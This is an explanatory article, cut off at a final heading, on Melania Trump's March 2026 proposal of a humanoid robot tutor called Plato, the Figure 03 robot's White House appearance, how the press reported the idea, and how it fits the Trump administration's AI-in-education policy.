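# Melania Trump's proposal for humanoid robot teachers

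## What happened at the White House summit in March 2026?

Melania Trump, the first lady of the United States, proposed the humanoid robot teacher on 25 March 2026 in a White House speech to guests from 45 countries, most of them spouses of national leaders. She asked them to imagine a robot called Plato that would teach children at home and adapt to each one. Plato does not exist, but a real household robot, Figure 03 from a Californian start-up, walked into the room beside her, gave a short greeting and left.

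A humanoid robot is shaped roughly like a person, with legs, arms and hands, so that it can work in places designed for people, with their stairs, door handles and kitchen counters. Plato would be a humanoid robot with a built-in AI tutor, which is software that teaches one student at a time by explaining, setting problems and responding to the answers. Most new AI tutors run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train the model on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next, piece by piece, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. An AI tutor can also run on a phone or laptop, without a robot body. The speech's other idea, personalized learning, is much older than this software. In personalized learning, a teacher or program adjusts the content, order and speed to each student, so that a child who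 has grasped fractions moves on while a classmate gets more practice.

### The coalition

The summit was the first large meeting of Fostering the Future Together, an international coalition that Melania Trump had announced in New York on 23 September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. Its members are the spouses of heads of state and government, or whoever fills that role. According to the White House's *First Lady Melania Trump Launches a Global Coalition for Children* (2025), its early aims included working with private companies to give children access to new education technology, such as artificial intelligence, robotics and blockchain, and sharing members' knowledge of the advantages and risks of AI.

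According to the coalition's official White House web page, *Fostering the Future Together*, a first spouse joins by publicly committing to bring advanced technology to children, teachers and parents at home, and to protect young people online. Membership is free, and large technology companies have agreed to supply their tools to member countries at little or no cost. The spouses, few of whom hold office themselves, are to work with their national governments. The page's example policies include digital literacy programs, training for parents, ways to report online harm, and AI tutoring tools that "support teachers and educators". The page does not mention humanoid robots, and the launch announcement mentioned only "robotics", so guests who had read the material in advance had little reason to expect a humanoid robot at the summit.

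Shortly before the meeting, the White House's *First Lady Melania Trump’s Fostering the Future Together Assembles Leaders* (2026) put attendance at 45 nations and 28 technology "entities". Melania Trump greeted 43 countries by name on the first morning. The United States and Saudi Arabia, which the White House had already listed as a member, would bring the total to 45. Besides spouses, the delegates included members of royal families and other senior representatives, according to the Summit of First Ladies and Gentlemen's *First Ladies and First Gentlemen gather at inaugural Fostering the Future Together*.

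The White House called the summit the largest international assembly that a first lady had ever hosted there. That record is fairly narrow. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that Presidents Obama and Biden each held summits of African leaders with more than 45 countries, though it judged Melania Trump's guest list to be more global.

### Day one at the State Department

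On Tuesday 24 March, the delegates met in a State Department auditorium for a four-part working session on AI in education, educational technology, digital literacy, and online safety. Panelists described what their countries were doing in each area. Several senior American officials also attended, including Education Secretary Linda McMahon and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios.

The White House named eight of the 28 technology organizations: OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI, Meta, Palantir, Adobe, Google and Zoom. The Associated Press (2026) reported that company representatives met the delegations over a lunch closed to the press. The program also included a technology exhibition.

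Melania Trump opened the day with a brief address. The full text, published in the White House's *First Lady Melania Trump Launches Fostering the Future Together*, mostly asks members to host regional meetings, carry out research and find partners among companies and neighboring countries. It does not mention robots. CNN's Klein reported in *Melania Trump brings an AI-powered robot to the White House* that she spent seven minutes in the room and left before the panel on AI in education.

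Olena Zelenska, the first lady of Ukraine, made the best-documented contribution to that panel. She said that education is "no longer one size fits all" and that Ukraine was working to bring AI into its schools and the rest of the country. She cited a national online learning platform, Diia.Education; a digital system for schools, Mriia; and a state center for AI. She presented this software and these institutions as a way to keep education going during a war. On the online safety panel, Sara Netanyahu, the wife of Israel's prime minister, argued that children cannot find their way through the digital world alone and "need protection".

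### Day two and the robot

The second day took place in the East Room of the White House and opened with the robot. The fullest descriptions, the Associated Press' *Melania Trump Shares the Spotlight With a Robot* (2026) and TechRadar's *The robots are here* (2026), are consistent with each other.

Melania Trump and the humanoid robot Figure 03 walked slowly down a red-carpeted hallway, side by side and in silence. She stopped at the entrance to the East Room. The robot crossed in front of her, walked around the panelists' table and stopped in the center of the room, facing the audience. After a pause, a female voice from the robot thanked the first lady for the invitation. It introduced the robot as "Figure 03, a humanoid built for the United States of America" and expressed gratitude for a role in a "historic movement" that would use education and technology to help children. The robot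 then waved as the voice welcomed the guests in 11 languages, including English. After a final thank-you, the robot walked behind the guests and back the way it had come.

Trump then began her speech by thanking "Figure 3", as the White House spells it, and calling it her "first American-made humanoid guest". The Washington Times (2026) reported that the robot was still wandering down the hall when she made the joke. The robot had left by the time she spoke about Plato, her imaginary teacher, and TechRadar observed that she did not equate the two.

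Figure 03 walked stiffly through a crowded room at the summit without falling over. That is not trivial, and Klein contrasted it with a Russian humanoid that had recently toppled in front of a crowd in Moscow. The audience stood in silence and took photographs; Klein thought they looked stunned. The robot gave no lesson, and no press account describes it answering a question, holding a conversation or meeting a child. Its greeting did not depend on what anyone in the room said or did.

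Figure AI, of Sunnyvale, California, makes the robot. Brett Adcock founded the company in 2022 and still runs it. Axios' *A glimpse at the humanoid future* (2026) values it at $39 billion and lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Jeff Bezos and OpenAI's start-up fund among its investors. Two of the companies at the summit, Microsoft and OpenAI, therefore had ties to the robot's maker. Figure AI introduced Figure 03 in October 2025 to do household chores such as laundry, cleaning and washing dishes, and had not yet put it on sale when it appeared at the White House.

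Adcock celebrated the visit as the first by any humanoid robot to the White House, a broader claim than Trump's joke about an American-made one. Gizmodo's *Was This Really the First Humanoid Robot at the White House?* found the claim plausible. President Obama had played football with Honda's humanoid Asimo, but in Tokyo. A disability advocate met him at the White House in 2015 through a remote device, but it was a screen on a wheeled base. The closest candidate for an earlier visitor is a Tomy Omnibot, a toy robot that Ronald Reagan received as a gift in Indiana in 1987. Nobody seems to know whether he took it home to Washington, and some definitions would count it only as "semi-humanoid" because it rolled on wheels.

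### Did the robot act on its own?

Adcock is the only person on record about how the robot was controlled. On the day of the event he posted that it was "as always fully autonomous", and the San Francisco news site SFist (2026) quoted the post. About a week later he gave a tour of his company for Sourcery's *First-Ever Full Tour of Figure's Humanoid HQ*, an admiring program with several corporate sponsors. When the host raised rumors of teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely, Adcock flatly denied them and said an AI model on board the robot controls it. But his denial was general, and he made it while they watched a different Figure 03 tidy a mock living room. Elsewhere on the tour, he said of the White House visit that someone had called the company and asked it to bring robots.

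Nobody outside Figure AI has reported checking whether a person was controlling Figure 03 remotely, and the White House's account of the day doesn't address this. At a Tesla event in 2024, guests played games with the company's Optimus humanoids and took drinks from them. It emerged later that people had been controlling some of the robots remotely, which Tesla had not advertised, as Fortune (2025) recalled. After the White House appearance, one Reddit user assumed the same of Figure 03, and the Daily Dot reported the comment as a guess. Tesla's conduct is a reason to want proof from its competitors, but it isn't evidence of what Figure AI did.

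Even if Adcock's word "autonomous" is accurate, it most naturally means that the robot kept its balance and found its way with no one at the controls. A robot can do that and still play back a prewritten text. What a teaching robot says matters much more than how it walks, and Adcock did not say in his post who wrote the greeting.

### What the other guests said

After Trump's speech, officials from nine countries presented their strategies for bringing technology into education, according to the White House, which named only the United States, France, Poland, the United Arab Emirates and Morocco. The other four were probably Kosovo, Sierra Leone, Panama and Malawi. An Associated Press photograph of the first lady's arrival shows representatives of all nine countries, and Polish Radio's *Poland's first lady speaks at White House event on children and tech* (2026) reports eight invited speakers,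 or nine with the host.

Trump gave the floor first to Brigitte Macron of France, whose reported remarks were mostly about dangers. She spoke about deepfakes, images or recordings in which AI imitates a real person. She wanted to keep children, especially those under three, away from phones and other mobile devices, and to limit their use of social media. The Reuters report in KSL's *Robot joins Melania Trump at White House event to tout AI teachers* adds that she promoted France's measures to restrict screen time and social media. Her concern about devices would seem to apply to a household machine that is "always available", as Trump said Plato would be, although no report says Macron made that connection. On 17 June, at the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, she hosted a discussion for leaders' spouses on protecting children in the age of AI, which the Summit of First Ladies and Gentlemen's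 *First Ladies discuss protecting children in the age of artificial intelligence* describes.

Marta Nawrocka of Poland put more emphasis on the benefits. She said the digital world is part of young people's everyday lives and a "tremendous opportunity for development". She therefore argued that parents and teachers need enough training to guide children, and that the people who design digital products should consider children's well-being from the start. Her stated goal was that "we do not leave children alone in the digital world".

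Melania Trump had also told the guests to balance optimism about technology with caution, so she and the two European speakers differed in emphasis. In the published reports, though, none of the other spouses commented on the robot teacher. They talked about phones, social media, platforms and school software, which children already use.

In her summit speech, Melania Trump praised attending companies, including Meta and Google, as "best-in-class". Hours later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google-owned YouTube liable for products that had led to harmful and addictive behavior in young users, according to CBS News' *Melania Trump pitches robots as potential educators for American schoolchildren* (2026).

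## What exactly did Melania Trump propose?

Plato, the robot teacher, takes up about 120 of the roughly 700 words in the speech that the White House published. Trump asked her guests to imagine the robot and then described what it would do, mostly in the future tense. She asked them to follow the summit with regional meetings, work with companies, wider access to technology, laws to protect children, partnerships with other member countries, and committees. None of those requests involved a robot, and she didn't ask anyone to build, buy or test one, so "proposal" is only a convenient word for the idea.

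In its summary of the speech, the White House listed three "pillars" that would shape the next generation: AI that personalizes learning, humanoid educators that students use as "at-home tools", and technology and education as a driver of the American economy. Trump used neither "pillar" nor "tool" in the speech, though she placed Plato in "the comfort of your home". The summary also separates personalized learning from humanoids, while Plato combines them in the speech.

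### The claims about Plato

Melania Trump began by predicting that AI will move "very soon" from phones to humanoids that "deliver utility". She gave no date, so the prediction is hard to prove wrong. It would be testable if she had named a year and the number of homes that would have a working humanoid by then.

Trump expected humanoids because people have built their surroundings to suit themselves, so a machine with a human shape fits in. People have built their surroundings that way, but her conclusion that humanoids are "uniquely suited" to such places is an engineering claim. Engineers could test it by giving a humanoid and a wheeled robot the same chores in the same houses. Being able to use stairs and door handles helps a robot do laundry, but it has little to do with teaching fractions, and Trump gave no reason why a human shape would help a child learn. To find out whether it does,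 researchers would have to compare the same AI tutor in a humanoid and on a tablet.

She said that access to literature, science, art, philosophy, mathematics and history "is now instantaneous", and that "Humanity's entire corpus of information" is available at home. Taken literally, this is false. Archives hold enormous amounts of paper that nobody has scanned, publishers charge for much of what is online, and language models make mistakes even about texts in their training data. Taken loosely, it is true, but a child in a household with a phone and internet access can already look up more or less whatever Plato could. Trump had made the point about phones herself on 2 March, when she presided over a meeting of the United Nations Security Council. According to the White House's *First Lady Melania Trump Addresses U.N. Security Council, Championing Peace Through Education* (2026), she said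 that a farmer on a remote Greek island could read the "vast treasury of human knowledge" through AI, and that almost anyone could reach it "in the palm of their hand". She put the number of people with a mobile device and internet access at roughly 6 billion.

The promise of a robot that is "always patient, and always available" is fairly safe on patience, because software doesn't get tired or irritated. Availability would depend on batteries, repairs, the internet connection and how many siblings share the robot. It is less clear whether these qualities help a child. A commentary in The Fulcrum argues that such a robot gets in the way of the difficulty, struggle and occasional failure children need to become resilient and reason independently. This is a good objection to a tutor that gives the answer whenever a child asks, but a much weaker one to a tutor that gives a hint and waits patiently.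 Researchers could compare students who get unlimited help with students whose tutor limits it, and later test both groups without help.

Trump also said that Plato would adapt "in real time" to a student's pace, prior knowledge "and even emotional state". These claims need different kinds of evidence. A program can estimate pace and prior knowledge from a child's answers, and researchers can check the estimates against the answers that follow. Researchers can't check feelings this way, so they would have to compare the machine's reading of a face or voice with what the child reports, or with the judgment of an adult who knows the child, and then find out whether the lesson improved as a result. *Melania Trump Introduces AI Humanoid; Says Robots Should Teach Kids*, an article in the right-wing magazine The New American, called the emotional claim perhaps the most shocking part of the speech.

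Trump's boldest forecast is that children will "predictably" develop "deeper critical thinking and independent reasoning abilities". She cited no evidence, and "predictably" seems to be a habit of speech. She told the Security Council that almost all communities would "predictably" gain access to knowledge within our lifetimes. She also used the word to introduce a forecast about AI and war in a November 2025 speech to Marines, which Fox News' *First lady Melania Trump says AI 'will take center stage'* reported.

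The published text has "deeper" critical thinking, while CBS News quoted her as saying "deep". The difference is small, but "deeper" implies comparing Plato with something, which could be an ordinary school week, a human tutor or the same software on a laptop. A robot might do better than an ordinary school week but worse than a human tutor. In a fair test, researchers would randomly assign children to Plato or one of these alternatives and measure their reasoning months later, on unfamiliar problems and without AI.

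Trump said children would also have more time for friends, sports and "interests beyond school", which she called a by-product. This hope depends on Plato teaching faster than whatever the child does now and on adults leaving the saved hours free, though she stated neither condition. A robot that gives lessons only after school would save time only if it shortened homework. Otherwise it would add another lesson to the day. Researchers could compare time diaries from families with and without an AI tutor to find out which happens.

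She ended the passage by saying that optimism needs caution and that children's safety "is always paramount". Only officials' decisions could show whether safety comes first, for example a decision to hold back a robot that teaches well but passes on what it hears in the home. The New American noted that she listed no threats or downsides. The closest she came to proposing a safety measure was earlier in the speech, when she suggested that members draft "groundbreaking legislation" to protect children, but she didn't say what it should contain.

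### The economic argument

Nearly half of the speech comes after the line about safety, and most of that half is about the economy. "Although academia is interesting, business is compelling", Trump told the guests, urging them to bring the public and private sectors together. In her account, companies innovate, government "creates scale" and capital markets finance the distribution of new technology. She gave no example, but for household robots this might mean that education ministries order them in bulk while investors pay for the factories.

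She then promised that efficiencies from AI would improve commerce, healthcare and food security, "ultimately lifting all economies". She also said the United States would raise the most technologically fluent and highly educated children in the world and so secure "long-term economic superiority". That would increase its GDP, attract foreign investment and give it control of intellectual property, which she called arguably the most important asset of the future.

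Most of Trump's listeners represented other countries. She told the guests that AI may "reset the modern world order" and that their children must be ready to rise within it. Although all economies can grow at the same time, only one country can have the best-educated children. She didn't explain what the coalition should do when its members' interests conflict with American superiority.

The argument that the United States would benefit is that AI will improve learning, better-educated people will found companies and invent things, and the economy will grow. This depends heavily on the forecast about critical thinking, because there is less reason to expect the later steps if AI tutors don't improve learning. None of the steps requires a humanoid. American companies could also help the economy by selling humanoids, and Trump introduced Figure 03 as American-made, but she didn't make that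 argument.

### What she left out

Trump said only that Plato would come "very soon", and she gave no price or budget. She announced no program or trial and named no company that would make the robot. She didn't give an age range, although a five-year-old learning to read needs a very different tutor from a 16-year-old studying calculus. She listed subjects but offered no curriculum, and she didn't say whether parents, school districts or the manufacturer would choose one.

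The published speech also doesn't contain the words "teacher", "classroom" or "parent", and "school" occurs once, in the phrase about interests beyond school. She therefore didn't call for schools to dismiss teachers or hire fewer of them, and she didn't promise that teachers would keep their role.

### Did she propose replacing teachers?

Many headlines did not make that claim. The Associated Press wrote that she shared the spotlight with a robot, and WTOP (2026), a Washington radio station, called it her "very robotic" guest. CBS News was more specific and also accurate. Its headline described robots as "potential educators", and its first paragraphs placed them in children's homes. The Nightly ran a Reuters report as *Melania Trump, humanoid robot at White House to tout AI teachers*, which is a fair summary. The New York Times' account, as summarized by SFist, is also fair. It said Trump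 promoted the idea that more children should be taught by "humanoid educators". The New American's "Says Robots Should Teach Kids" presents her invitation to imagine something as a recommendation, which is only a slight exaggeration given her enthusiasm.

Other outlets went further:

- Raw Story's *Melania Trump proposes resurrecting 'Plato' as 'humanoid' robot* (2026) added "to replace teachers" in its headline. The article states that she spoke about using the device this way, but none of the lines it quotes mentions teachers. She also gave the robot the philosopher's name without suggesting that anyone recreate him.
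- Black Enterprise's *Nanny 2.0* (2026) reported that she wants to "swap teachers for algorithms", and moved the robot from the home to the public school classroom.
- Salon (2026) called the idea "a GOP proposal to replace human teachers with robots". She hadn't presented it as party policy, or as policy of any kind.
- The American Federation of Teachers, or AFT, a union with 1.8 million members, said that she had "launched an initiative" to replace human teachers. The only initiative she launched at the summit was the coalition itself.

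Religion News Service's *Melania's robotic 'modest proposal'* (2026) made a different mistake by reporting that Trump called the robot at the White House a prototype of Plato. She did not link the two in the published speech.

The "replace" headlines misreport what Trump said, but they have some basis as guesses about where her idea might lead. She called Plato an "educator", which is a job title. Plato would cover most academic subjects, judge each student's level and respond to the student's feelings, which is a large part of what a teacher does in a lesson. Trump described no role for a human in this. Her promise of free time would also be easiest to keep if lessons at home replaced some school hours.

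But the evidence that she meant a supplement to school is stronger. She described the robot in the home, her office called it an at-home tool on the same day, and "interests beyond school" makes little sense unless children still have school. Plato most closely resembles a private tutor. For a family that already educates its children at home, such a robot could become the main teacher, and nothing she said rules that out. Trump rejected the idea of replacing teachers on 4 April, when she wrote in *Melania Trump launches global coalition to empower children through AI, technology* (2026) that AI "is not intended to replace teachers with humanoids". Her audience on 25 March had not heard that clarification.

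Something similar had happened after her speech to the Marines. Fox News ran a headline about AI taking "center stage in the theater of war". Quinn's article for the British radio station LBC, *Melania Trump tells soldiers they will be replaced by AI robots*, reported the same speech as a warning to the troops about their jobs.

### Her earlier statements on AI and children

Trump had been talking about AI and education for about seven months before the summit, and for most of that time her idea of teaching did not include robots. In August 2025 she launched a national AI competition for students and educators. The White House's *First Lady Melania Trump Launches Nationwide Presidential AI Challenge* (2025) quotes a video in which she drew on her experience of using AI to make an audiobook and spoke about the technology's potential and risks.

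"The robots are here" comes from her remarks to a White House task force on AI education on 4 September 2025, which the White House (2025) published in full. She was referring to self-driving cars, surgical robots, military drones, automated factories and "first-generation humanoids", which she cited as products of private investment and signs of economic growth to come. She didn't suggest that any of these machines would teach, the role she later proposed for Plato.

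In the same September remarks, she called this AI's "primitive stage" and said that adults should treat AI as they would their own children, "empowering, but with watchful guidance". When she described AI teaching children in March, she didn't say who would supervise it. Axios' *Melania on AI in education* noted that nobody at the September event discussed children's safety or mental health, even though recent news reports had described teenagers who died by suicide after engaging with AI chatbots. Trump had campaigned for children's online safety in other settings, so her line about caution in the Plato speech fit her earlier work.

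She gave her fullest advice to children in January 2026, in a video talk that reached thousands of schools through Zoom. The text is in the White House's *First Lady Melania Trump Inspires America's Children to be Curious*. She was enthusiastic about using AI to make films, clothes, music and games, but told the students never to use it "as a quick solution" and to "never surrender your thinking to AI". She wanted them to use it as a tool, not a replacement for their "personal intelligence". She ranked asking good questions, and looking "beyond the first answer", above every other skill in the AI era.

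The January talk and the Plato speech can fit together, because a robot that asked questions, waited for an attempt and made the student defend an answer would train the habits Trump recommended to schoolchildren. The historical Plato would be a good model, since Socrates mostly asks questions in many of Plato's dialogues. But Trump didn't describe her robot this way. She emphasized instant access to information, which also makes AI tempting as a quick solution.

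The two speeches differ most over what produces good thinking. In January, Trump said it depended on the student, who had to be patient, stay curious and avoid letting AI do the work. In March, she described the robot as patient and said critical thinking would follow "predictably", with no condition on how children used it. She restored the condition on 27 March in a reply to her critics, writing that children "can" develop these abilities "by using AI as a tool", as quoted in East Wing Magazine's *Teachers' Union Leader Rebukes Melania Trump's AI Advocacy*.

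## How does the idea fit the administration's AI-in-education policy?

The Trump administration wants American children to become fluent in AI, the country to stay ahead of its rivals, and technology companies to help with both. A robot teacher suits those aims, but it isn't part of the policy. Neither President Trump's 2025 order on AI education nor the official web page of its best-known program mentions humanoid teachers, and there is no sign of a federal grant, pilot or budget line for them.

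Most of the policy concerns teaching children about AI rather than using AI to teach them, as Plato would. The administration also encourages teaching with AI, but its official documents mostly deal with its use in schools, with a teacher in charge.

### The April 2025 order

President Trump signed the executive order on 23 April 2025, 11 months before the summit. *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (White House, 2025) makes it national policy to promote AI literacy through "the appropriate integration of AI into education", training for educators and early exposure to the technology. The order binds only federal agencies. States and school districts run the public schools and cover roughly nine-tenths of their cost, so the president can influence schools mainly through the federal grants that cover most of the rest.

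The order created a White House task force under the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, a post that Michael Kratsios holds. Its members include the secretaries of education, labor, agriculture and energy, and the head of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research. President Trump divided the work among them:

- The task force had 90 days to plan a Presidential AI Challenge for students and educators. It also had to seek partnerships with companies, universities and nonprofits, which would produce online material on AI literacy and critical thinking.
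- The education secretary had 90 days to explain how schools could use existing grants for AI, and 120 days to start favoring AI in grants for teacher training.
- The NSF had 120 days to start giving priority to research on AI in education. The agriculture secretary had to do the same through 4-H, a network of youth clubs, and the advisory services that universities run for farmers and families.
- The labor secretary had to seek more apprenticeships in AI-related jobs and support AI courses and certificates for high school students.

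Some of these duties are firm, such as issuing guidance by a set date, but others are loose. An agency that must "seek to establish" partnerships or "take steps to prioritize" AI can comply by doing a lot or very little. The order provides no new money. It points to existing grants and industry contributions, and everything in it is "subject to the availability of appropriations", meaning Congress must already have provided the funds. The order also gives no one a right they can enforce in court, so a family couldn't use it to demand an AI tutor.

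The item in the order closest to Plato is "high-impact tutoring", which the instructions to the education secretary list among the uses of AI that grants might support. In education research, that phrase usually means frequent sessions with the same trained tutor, one-on-one or in a very small group, often during the school day. The order doesn't specify whether AI should assist or replace the tutor.

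The policy is clearer about classroom teachers. President Trump wanted AI to reduce their "time-intensive administrative tasks", and he wanted all educators trained to bring AI into every subject. He also wanted AI to improve teacher evaluation, though teachers might not find that helpful.

### Guidance and grants from the Education Department

Education Secretary Linda McMahon issued the guidance on 22 July 2025, the last day of the 90-day period. In *Melania Trump details "super intelligence" initiative for American students*, Giella (2026) treats it as part of the same push to get schools to adopt AI.

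The guidance covers two kinds of federal grants. Congress sets the rules for distributing formula grants, such as the Title I money for schools with many poor students. Applicants compete for discretionary grants, and the department picks the winners. McMahon told recipients of both that they could spend the money on AI if the purchase served the purpose of the grant, but the guidance doesn't require them to. She repeated the order's examples of teaching materials, tutoring, and advice on colleges and careers. She also listed principles for responsible use, the first of which is that educators should lead.

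The department also proposed a "supplemental priority" on AI for its discretionary grants. Once the priority is final, officials can attach it to a grant competition and accept only applications that meet it, give those applications extra points, or invite them without giving them preference. This can change who wins grants, but it doesn't increase the total funding.

The order does not forbid a district from buying a humanoid with such a grant, because its list of uses is open-ended. The district would still have to show that the cost was reasonable and that the robot served the grant's purpose. That would be hard to show for Figure 03, which its maker designed for housework. The money also goes to schools, states and other institutions, while Melania Trump's proposal puts Plato in the family home.

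### The company pledges

On 30 June 2025 the White House announced that more than 60 companies and other organizations had pledged to support AI education for four years. They could give money, software, teaching materials, training or expert advice. By 4 September, when Melania Trump hosted the task force's second meeting, more than 135 had made the pledge, according to the White House's *First Lady Melania Trump Hosts a Meeting* (2025).

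The pledge is voluntary, so each company decides what to give, and no agency can penalize one that gives little. Free software is also a cheap way to find customers, since a school that builds its lessons around a product may later have to pay for it.

This is the part of the policy that could most easily bring a humanoid into a school, because a robot maker could offer a few machines to a willing district without any appropriation, grant competition or rule change. No robot maker seems to have announced such an offer.

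### The Presidential AI Challenge

Melania Trump has made the Challenge her own part of the policy. When she launched it in August 2025, she called it "the first step" in giving the next generation a basic understanding of AI, according to the White House. *Melania Trump Issues an AI Challenge for Students* (Prothero and Langreo, 2025) described it as part of a broader effort to spread AI throughout K-12 schooling.

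Entry to the Presidential AI Challenge is voluntary. Children form teams, usually with an adult's help, and use AI to tackle a problem in their community. The *Presidential AI Challenge Fact Sheet* (2025) from IMLS, the federal agency that supports museums and libraries, lists helping educators to "confidently guide students" as one aim. The same phrase appears in the April order.

At a lunch in late April, Melania Trump told congressional spouses that almost 3,000 schools had joined the White House AI Workshop, where she gave her January video talk (White House, *First Lady Melania Trump Leads Call for Shared Commitment to Transform Lives*, 2026). The country has roughly 100,000 public schools, so the workshop reached a small share of them.

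The first Challenge ended on 9 June 2026, when Melania Trump honored six winning teams at the White House. More than 20,000 students had taken part, from every state and from 49 military-run schools in 10 countries, according to the White House's *First Lady Melania Trump Honors America's Next Generation of Top AI Talent* (2026). That is about one for every 2,500 public school students, a respectable turnout for a new contest but too small to do much for national AI literacy by itself.

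One winning high school project used computer vision, software that interprets images, to identify hotel rooms in criminal investigations. Another was a navigation system for visually impaired people in cities. Winning projects from younger students included an anti-bullying app and a project to detect neglected buildings in street photographs. Homework Helper, from four students at an intermediate school in Alcoa, Tennessee, sounds the most like Plato. In all of these projects, the students work out what AI should do for other people, which is different from being taught by a machine.

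At the ceremony, Melania Trump said AI allows "more personalized education", which would "unlock growth in America's economy". She had made the same argument in March alongside a robot, but no robot appeared with her this time. The other half of her public program that week was about new accounts for young people in foster care, according to the White House's *First Lady Melania Trump’s Remarkable Week Empowering Youth through AI Challenge* (2026).

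### The North Carolina visit

On 15 September 2026, Melania Trump visited Mountain View Elementary School in Jefferson, North Carolina, and announced an arrangement with the chipmaker Nvidia and StudyFetch, a company whose software turns course material into notes and practice questions and includes a tutoring chatbot. *Melania Trump anuncia alianza con NVIDIA para integrar IA en escuelas* (Estrada, 2026) reports that about 1,500 students in Ashe County will have StudyFetch for four years and that Nvidia will donate 100 Jetson Nano kits. The kits are small computers that can run AI programs without sending data elsewhere, and hobbyists often build robots around them.

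Melania Trump invited the pupils to imagine new uses for the technology, including robots of their own design. She also told them that the United States must lead in AI, according to PBS News' *First lady Melania Trump says kids need to learn AI 'to lead'* (2026).

Ashe County is therefore getting a software AI tutor and some parts for building robots that don't teach. Four years is long enough to compare the county's results with those of similar counties, which could provide useful evidence. However, no report of the visit mentions an evaluation, and a comparison would be much stronger if some schools, chosen by lottery, had started later than others.

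### From "AI" to "SI"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. He argued that today's systems do far more than the founders of the field imagined when they chose the old name.

The federal term "superintelligence" (SI) covers whatever already counted as AI under an existing statute, according to Giella. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. The April 2025 order uses the same statute. A spelling program that predicts which words a child will get wrong could therefore qualify as SI. AI researchers usually use the word much more narrowly, for a machine that outperforms people at practically every mental task. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*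 (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that President Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. The deadline was 28 November.

The Challenge changed its name too, to the Presidential SI Challenge. ORISE, the Energy Department's institute for science education, runs its website. For the 2027 contest, students again create projects that explore, develop or apply the technology, and educators design new ways to teach "with or about SI" in classrooms. A teacher could presumably enter a lesson that uses a robot, but the teacher would still design the lesson.

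The new element is the First Lady Seal of SI Readiness, an award for schools. A school earns it by completing simple and complex milestones and sending in evidence. Schools can sign up until 18 December 2026 and have until 30 April 2027 to finish. The seal certifies that a school has prepared for AI in the ordinary sense. It doesn't measure whether students learn more, and a school doesn't need a robot to get it.

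### Has she returned to the idea?

Melania Trump has hardly mentioned robot teachers since her reply to critics on 27 March and her clarification on 4 April. In late April she recalled the summit, gave the number of countries involved and named seven of the technology companies, but left out both Plato and the robot that had walked in beside her. Her June remarks at the awards ceremony don't mention them either. In North Carolina she spoke of robots, but as something for children to design. On 20 November, Giella recounted the March speech about Plato and reported no new plan.

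Melania Trump hasn't withdrawn the idea, but she may have dropped it or decided that it distracted from the rest of her work. She has followed up on her March requests to guests, including the one for regional meetings. The White House's *First Lady Melania Trump’s Fostering the Future Together Grows Its International Momentum* (2026) announced four large gatherings on 10 November, across the United States, Asia, Europe and the Caribbean.

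Her tone has also become more careful. In an interview on 23 September, she called for vigilance and more education about AI (Hays, 2026, *Melania Trump urges AI 'vigilance,' says Americans need to get educated*). On Fox Business on 20 November, she said that she uses AI for research but that "we need to be vigilant and not believe everything" it produces.

This is sensible advice for adults, who can often tell when an answer looks wrong and know where to check. A six-year-old learning to read usually can't, so if vigilance is necessary, someone else has to be vigilant for a young child with a robot tutor.

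### Where a robot teacher fits the policy

Plato fits best with the administration's enthusiasm for private companies, since a household robot would have to come from one. The April order relies on industry for teaching material, and the pledge relies on it for nearly everything. President Trump also named a technology advisory council on the day of the Plato speech.

The proposal also closely fits the policy's emphasis on international competition. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances AI Education for American Youth* (2025) says early AI training is meant to maintain "America's global dominance" in the technology. The order never names China, but China is the obvious rival, and Giella writes that Melania Trump has echoed her husband's emphasis on it. A few weeks before the order, Beijing's education authorities announced at least eight hours of AI lessons a year for every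 pupil in the city. An American-made humanoid in American homes would suit this competitive aim regardless of how much people learned from it.

The proposal would do less for AI fluency than it might seem. The order's goal is for young people to "use and create" the next generation of AI. A child with a robot tutor would get plenty of practice using one product, but that wouldn't teach the child how the product works or when it fails. The robot could also give lessons on AI, but so could a teacher or a website.

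The proposal departs from the administration's policy most clearly on the role of teachers. The order calls for training them, the guidance puts them in the lead, the Challenge's fact sheet has them guiding students, and the coalition's web page describes tools that support them. In a 2023 report on AI and teaching, the Education Department under President Biden had already rejected the idea of replacing teachers with AI. Melania Trump's speech left teachers out, but her clarification of 4 April brought her back in line with that position.

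McMahon has praised Alpha School, a private chain where children spend about two hours a day doing academic work with software and the adults are "guides" rather than conventional teachers. Her praise suggests that some officials would accept a much larger role for machines than the administration's official documents describe.

### A smaller Education Department

While the administration was asking schools to use more AI, it was dismantling much of the agency that would help them do it. On 11 March 2025 the Education Department announced that it would cut its staff from 4,133 to about 2,200. Nine days later President Trump ordered McMahon to prepare to close the department as far as the law allowed, since only Congress can abolish it. Within five weeks he signed the AI education order, which gave her a list of new tasks. The Supreme Court let the layoffs go ahead on 14 July, eight days before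 she issued the AI guidance.

The cuts eliminated the Office of Educational Technology, which had written the 2023 report on AI. In November 2025 the department also began handing day-to-day management of Title I and other large school programs to the Labor Department. Districts now have fewer specialists to ask about using Title I money to buy an AI tutor.

The administration cut research even more deeply. In February 2025 it canceled 89 contracts, worth close to $900 million, at the Institute of Education Sciences, the department's research arm. The layoffs in March then removed about nine-tenths of the institute's staff. The institute runs the What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews studies of teaching methods and products so that schools know which results they can trust. At the NSF, which was to study AI in education under the April order, officials canceled more than a thousand grants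 that spring, and the education directorate was among the hardest hit. Courts and later decisions reversed some of these cancellations.

In its defense, the administration argues that the department spent decades and a great deal of money without raising test scores, and that states know their schools better. This argument about who should run schools doesn't carry over easily to research. A trial of an AI tutor is expensive, its results are useful to every state, and no single state has much reason to pay for it. The institute used to pay researchers to test claims like Melania Trump's forecast that Plato would "predictably" improve children's reasoning. Companies can fund such trials themselves, but they stand to benefit from favorable results.

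### Limits in the states

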